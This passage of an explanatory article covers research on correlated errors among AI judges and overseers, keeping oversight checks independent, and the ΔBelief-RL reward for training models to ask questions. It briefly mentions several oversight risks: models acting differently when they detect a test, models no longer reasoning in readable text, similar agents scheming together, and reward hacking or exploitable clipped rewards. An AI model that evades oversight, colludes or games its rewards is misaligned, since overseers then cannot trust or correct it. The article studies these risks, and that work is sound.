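The third step is uncertain even on the paper's own results. Models become more similar as they become more capable, but similarity generally influenced the largest judges in Strüber's experiment less than the small ones. These two effects counteract each other, and the experiment doesn't establish which will be stronger.

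More similar mistakes also don't have to mean more failures, because better models make fewer mistakes overall. If two overseers each err on a share $p$ of cases and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share on which both err is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With the averages that Hossain and colleagues report, this formula implies that on RewardBench two of the small open judges would both be wrong about 16% of the time, and two of the three frontier judges about 5% of the time. If two judges were as accurate as the frontier ones but made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong less than 1% of the time. So two of the newer frontier judges are less likely to both be wrong than two of the small ones, but adding a second frontier judge gives much less protection than its accuracy suggests.

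The frontier judges did worse on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about the safety of answers. They were right only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Two of them would both be wrong in about 21% of cases, slightly more than the 19% for the open judges. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the dataset's labels, which are partly a matter of opinion.

The last step of the argument also extrapolates far beyond the data. Choosing the wrong answer in an exam is different from failing to notice that another model is doing something harmful. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing it.

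It also matters which mistakes overseers share. Shared false alarms waste time, but if all the overseers approve the same harmful action, nobody stops it. CAPA doesn't distinguish between these cases. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows mathematically that the same level of agreement can occur with very different correlations between errors. It recommends measures like CAPA only for a first screening.

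Goel and colleagues acknowledge that all their results are correlations and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

### What Strüber said about it

Strüber (2025) summarised the paper in a Bluesky thread on 7 February 2025. He wrote that as capabilities increase, people will rely more on AI oversight for both evaluation and training, and called it concerning that "more capable models are making more similar mistakes". He went further than the paper on architecture, writing that switching to Mamba does not reduce similarity, but the comparison with outside models shows that it does.

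Strüber also argued that researchers should use similarity more often to compare models. The first of his three questions for future research was whether the similarity of models' reasoning can be measured in free text. Such a measure would allow tests closer to how people use chatbots.

Strüber also asked how correlated "our research bets" are. He didn't elaborate, but the paper discusses the same idea for safety methods, where a second safeguard helps only if it works in cases where the first fails. Its example is unlearning, which researchers had proposed as a complement to training models to refuse harmful requests. Later work found that the two methods have similar effects.

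The paper also suggests that in systems of several AI agents, similarity could help the agents cooperate, but could also help them scheme together.

Press coverage overstated the evidence. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes* reported that greater differences between models "led to better learning outcomes", although the paper found only a correlation. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for policymakers, uses the 60% figure from Kim and colleagues to warn that agreement between AI agents can be a sign of shared failure, but leaves out that random choices would match 33% of the time.

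### Keeping checks independent

Using models from different companies is not enough to make checks independent. In the RewardBench tests, frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as different Gemini models did. Pairs of one frontier judge and one small open judge shared far fewer, with a correlation of only 0.07. But adding weak judges can lower accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, while GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%.

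Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised judging models and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. The results do not show whether this was due to a weakness the judges shared or to inconsistent human ratings.

Tieman and Markou offer a way to look for independence between models before any of them fails. They used file compression to measure how similar the sequential patterns in two models' ordinary writing are. The pairs with the least similar writing had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most similar writing. No one has yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a group of them more reliable.

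The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats independence as one part of a larger problem. For *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. The main ones include models ceasing to reason in readable text and models behaving differently when they detect a test. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing oversight methods largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that may not last.

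The institute's report recommends combining different methods, such as reading a model's reasoning, monitoring its actions and examining its internal activity. It also advises developers to keep some sources of evidence out of training, and to choose sources that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones used in training. In a personal note on the forum LessWrong, Taylor also calls for research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail together.

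## How can a language model learn to ask better questions?

The 2026 paper presents ΔBelief-RL, a method that rewards a language model for each question that raises the probability it gives to the right answer. Auzina and colleagues used it to train two small models on the game Twenty Questions. Both found the secret word more often than models trained without this reward and than far larger models not trained on the game. A similar reward already existed for search agents. A weakness of this version is that it counts increases in probability but ignores decreases.

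Strüber co-led the development of the idea with Auzina, Goel and Prabhu, and the training with Auzina and Hernández-Gutiérrez. Within the training, he led data curation and the tuning of settings such as the learning rate.

### One reward for a whole game

In Twenty Questions, one player tries to find a secret word by asking the other yes-or-no questions. Twenty answers can in principle tell apart about a million words (2²⁰), far more than the 10,000 most common English nouns from which the secret words are drawn here. But of the two models the team started from, Qwen3-4B won only 5% of its games before training, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B won none.

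If a model is rewarded only for winning, narrowing the word down to a kind of apple and then running out of turns earns the same zero as asking nonsense questions throughout. Credit assignment means working out which questions helped.

The team adapted a reinforcement learning method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model plays several games with the same secret word, and GRPO turns each game's total reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

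$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

A positive advantage makes what the model wrote in that game more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. StarPO, the main method the team compared against, gives every turn of a game the same advantage. If all the games for a word earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that word.

Turn-by-turn GRPO instead computes an advantage for each turn from that turn's reward. Training on one game can then make the model more likely to ask some of that game's questions and less likely to ask others.

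### Belief as a measure of progress

To reward a single question, the team needed to measure whether it helped. After each reply, they combine the conversation so far with a prompt for the secret word, and calculate the probability that the model gives to the correct one. This is the model's belief:

$$b_t=p_\theta(y\mid h_t,e)$$

Here $y$ is the secret word, $h_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, $e$ is the prompt, and $\theta$ stands for the model's current parameters. ΔBelief is the change in the logarithm of the belief after one turn:

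$$\Delta\text{Belief}_t=\ln b_t-\ln b_{t-1}$$

With the logarithm, a rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.04 earns the same reward as a rise from 0.2 to 0.8, because both multiply the probability by four. With plain probabilities, early questions would earn almost no reward, since the model starts with a tiny probability for most nouns. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model rewarded with the plain probability of the reference answer learns nothing if it starts with almost no chance of reaching that answer.

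A model earns no reward for becoming sure of the wrong word, so the page for the released 4B model, *∆Belief-RL Post-trained Model*, is not quite right to describe the reward as one for reducing the model's uncertainty.

It was an open question whether these probabilities track progress. In the 2025 workshop paper *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents*, Strüber and his co-authors found that Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs, even when question quality was controlled for. Fine-tuning taught the models to update them coherently. The measurements also helped detect reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the task as intended.

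The 2026 paper adds two checks. In the first, the Qwen models' belief in the secret word rose on average during games played by DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 670 billion parameters, and it rose faster in games that ended in a win. In the second, fine-tuned models proposed eight questions per turn, and the game continued with the one whose simulated reply raised the belief most. Success rates rose at every model size, though part of that rise may come from having eight chances per turn to name the word.

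### What clipping does to the reward

The reward for each turn has three parts:

$$r_t=r^{\text{eog}}+\lambda\,\max(\Delta\text{Belief}_t,0)+r_p$$

The first part rewards winning. The middle part is the belief reward, which has a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 and is clipped at zero, so a fall in belief is not penalized. The last part penalizes long games and repeated or invalid questions.

If a reply raises the belief from 0.01 to 0.04, ΔBelief is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the belief reward is 0.14. If the next reply lowers the belief to 0.02, the belief reward for that turn is zero.

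Without clipping, the changes over a game of $T$ turns add up to the total change in belief, because all the values in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\ln b_t-\ln b_{t-1})=\ln b_T-\ln b_0$$

A detour that ends where it began therefore earns nothing. With clipping it earns something, as happens here if the belief recovers to 0.04:

| Change in belief | Unclipped | Clipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.04 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
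| 0.04 to 0.02 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Total | 1.39 | 2.08 |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, note the same weakness in their reward for progress on a task. Without clipping, an agent can't gain reward by returning to an earlier state, but they don't guarantee this for the clipped version they mostly use.

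Because of the penalties, a small detour lowers the total reward. The paper's appendix lists a penalty of 0.05, apparently for each turn, so the detour in the table adds 0.07 in reward but loses 0.10 for the extra turns. A two-turn detour raises the total only if the belief falls and recovers by a factor of more than about 2.7. Bigger swings did occur, with ΔBelief ranging from about −22 to 24. But if the algorithm credits each question only with its own turn's reward, the question that lowered the belief gets no credit for the recovery.

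Clipping can also reward unfounded confidence. Suppose two words are equally likely, and an uninformative reply raises the model's probability for one of them to 90%. ΔBelief is 0.59 if that word is right and −1.61 if it is wrong. The unclipped average is −0.51, which discourages such questions, but the clipped average is 0.29.

The team chose clipping because it worked best in training. Unclipped rewards produced large, often negative updates that outweighed the reward for winning, and squeezing the values into a fixed range removed too much information. The team ran another ablation, which removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Success on the training words was highest with all the penalties in place, and the constant penalty per turn did the most to keep training stable.

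Neither experiment directly tests whether models learn to exploit detours. But ΔBelief-RL reduced the number of questions per game and the share of repeated questions faster than StarPO did, which is evidence against widespread padding.

The weight also has to stay small. Training was stable at 0.05 and worked best at 0.1, but it collapsed at 0.5 or more, possibly because a single large ΔBelief could then earn far more than winning. The largest single rise would earn about 2.4 points at a weight of 0.1 and 12 at 0.5, compared with 2 for winning.

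### Training and results

The data curation that Strüber led started from the 10,000 nouns. The team used Grok 3 mini to remove words unsuited to the game, had Gemini 2.0 Flash play each remaining word 32 times, and dropped the words it never found. That left 4,678, from which the team drew four separate sets:

- 341 words for fine-tuning, using Gemini's shortest winning games as examples
- 1,000 words for reinforcement learning, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for the fine-tuned model
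- 198 words for validation, meaning the choice of settings
- 433 words for the final test

The appendix gives 238 and 487 for the last two sets, but the results fit 433. The 4B model's 63.97% in the table below, for example, is 277 words out of 433, and no whole number of words out of 487 gives that percentage.

Each model played every test word eight times, with Qwen3-14B answering the questions.

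| Model | Average success rate | Words found at least once in eight games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned only | 9.97% | 32.03% |
| Qwen3-1.7B with StarPO | 16.54% | 45.73% |
| Qwen3-1.7B with ΔBelief-RL | 24.80% | 53.10% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned only | 13.34% | 36.87% |
| Qwen3-4B with StarPO | 24.36% | 59.12% |
| Qwen3-4B with ΔBelief-RL | 33.72% | 63.97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.35% | 47.34% |
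| Qwen3-235B | 8.83% | 27.71% |

These figures come from Auzina and colleagues' project page. Two tables in the paper instead list the 4B model's average as 35.65%, which would widen its lead.

The 1.7B model trained with ΔBelief-RL does about as well as the 4B model trained with StarPO. At the 4B size, ΔBelief-RL leads StarPO by 9.4 points, but the lead shrinks to 4.9 when one win in eight games counts as success. Much of the gain therefore comes from more reliably finding words that StarPO also finds some of the time.

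The comparison with StarPO is reasonably fair. StarPO used the same reward for winning and penalties, and the team reported its best result from four combinations of settings for each model size. But StarPO lacks both the belief reward and the turn-by-turn advantages, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

The comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2 is less fair. The game ends as soon as a question mentions the secret word, even as one of several examples. The trained models learned to use this rule. For instance, they ask whether a plant is a vegetable "such as" a carrot, an onion or a potato, which tests a category and three guesses at once. The instructions to the questioner don't mention the rule, so a model that hasn't practised the game has had no chance to learn it.

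The questions are still far from ideal. In one example from the paper, the 4B model learned that the secret word was an apple, a pear or an orange, then asked five questions only about other fruits, such as bananas and grapes. It finally won by listing three kinds of apple, including the secret word, "honeycrisp".

### Longer games and unfamiliar tasks

Training games had at most 20 turns, but the models kept improving when the team allowed 50. The project page lists the 4B model's gain as 26 percentage points, against 13 for StarPO, but the paper lists 26 points as the model's lead over StarPO at 50 turns. By the project page's figures, that lead would be about 22 points.

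The models were also tested with answering players other than the one used in training. The 4B model won 37.64% of its games when DeepSeek-V3.2 answered, slightly more than with the training answerer. When Qwen3-235B answered, it won 31.18%, and its lead over the model with only fine-tuning fell from about 22 points to 14, partly because the fine-tuned model did better.

The team then tested the models on tasks they had not trained on. In *Guess My City*, the model tries to work out the other player's home city; in *Murder Mystery*, it investigates a crime; and in *Customer Service*, it diagnoses a fault. The table shows the lead over StarPO on a first attempt, in percentage points.

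| Task | Number of cases | Lead at 1.7B | Lead at 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guess My City* | 185 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| *Murder Mystery* | 50 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| *Customer Service* | 200 | 5.1 | 11.1 |

The result for *Guess My City* is the easiest to trust, because the team checked that models didn't name several cities at once. The lead is largest on *Murder Mystery*, but that game has only 50 cases, each with at most five suspects, and it had no such check.

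Language models answered the questions in all these tasks, and they made mistakes. In one *Customer Service* game about a vibrating car, the ΔBelief-RL model traced the problem to a worn engine mount in ten questions. The StarPO model got stuck asking about car brands, and the simulated customer made this worse by repeatedly switching between owning a Honda and a Toyota.

In a fourth task, the model had three turns to learn a user's preferences before giving advice. ΔBelief-RL improved scores by up to 15%. DeepSeek-V3.2 both played the user and graded the advice, so this result depends on a language model's judgment.

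### Similar rewards before and since

Wang, Dai and colleagues proposed a closely related reward in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* in October 2025, four months before the ΔBelief preprint. *A²TGPO* (2026), which refines their method, describes its signal as the change at each turn in the probability that the model gives to the true answer. The ΔBelief paper's related work section doesn't mention the 2025 method, and presents measuring belief after each interaction as what distinguishes ΔBelief from earlier methods. The paper's newer contribution is to apply the idea to asking questions and to show that the skill carries over to other tasks.

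ΔBelief-RL measures belief with the model being trained, so its measure of progress shifts as the model learns. Some later methods use a frozen copy of the model instead. *CIGPO* (2026) does this to avoid the drift and still rewards the same difference in log-probability.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, also use a frozen model, but handle extreme values without clipping the belief changes. They take the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, which is zero when the model gives the answer a probability of 1, and reward each step according to the proportion of the remaining gap to zero that it closes. Halving the gap earns ln 2, whatever the gap's size. Steps that widen the gap lose reward, so a detour that returns to the same point earns nothing overall. The full method also spreads credit over several steps, so these gains and losses don't cancel exactly.

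Tao and colleagues trained models to search a large document collection for answers. On the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, a 4B model's score rose from 7.2 to 35.6 and a 30B model's from 8.4 to 42.6. This is good evidence that rewards of this kind work beyond guessing games and on models larger than those in the ΔBelief paper.

Even if the reward counts falls in belief, it still depends on the hidden answer, so a lucky shift in belief can earn credit in a single game. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) remove this luck in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*. They use visual puzzles in which the simulator can calculate exactly how likely each answer is, given what the agent has seen. The agent earns reward for gathering more evidence while several answers remain possible, and for answering once the evidence is sufficient. On three benchmarks, the share of games in which agents answered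 with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51%, from 0.4% to 12%, and from 36% to 74%.

Those agents learned to wait longer before answering, but their individual steps did not become more informative. The method also needs a simulator that can list every possible answer, which a conversation with a customer doesn't provide.

### When there is no single right answer

ΔBelief-RL needs a known correct answer only during training. The method suits guessing games and faults with a known cause, but not open research questions, and it is a poor fit for tasks with several good answers. Auzina and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding belief in one reference answer could make a model's output less varied, and that the probability it assigns to an answer may not capture what it believes on subjective questions.

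Two other methods from 2026 reward individual turns without a reference answer. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) groups a model's own final answers by meaning and rewards turns that increase support for the group containing that attempt's final answer. It gives more weight to groups it estimates to be more reliable. However, if most attempts make the same mistake, this could reinforce the mistake.

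*InfoPO* (2026) rewards a turn when the reply changes what the agent does next. It proves that an agent can't reliably identify a user's hidden intention without a minimum amount of information from such replies. But gathering this information doesn't guarantee success, because a reply can also make the agent's next step worse.
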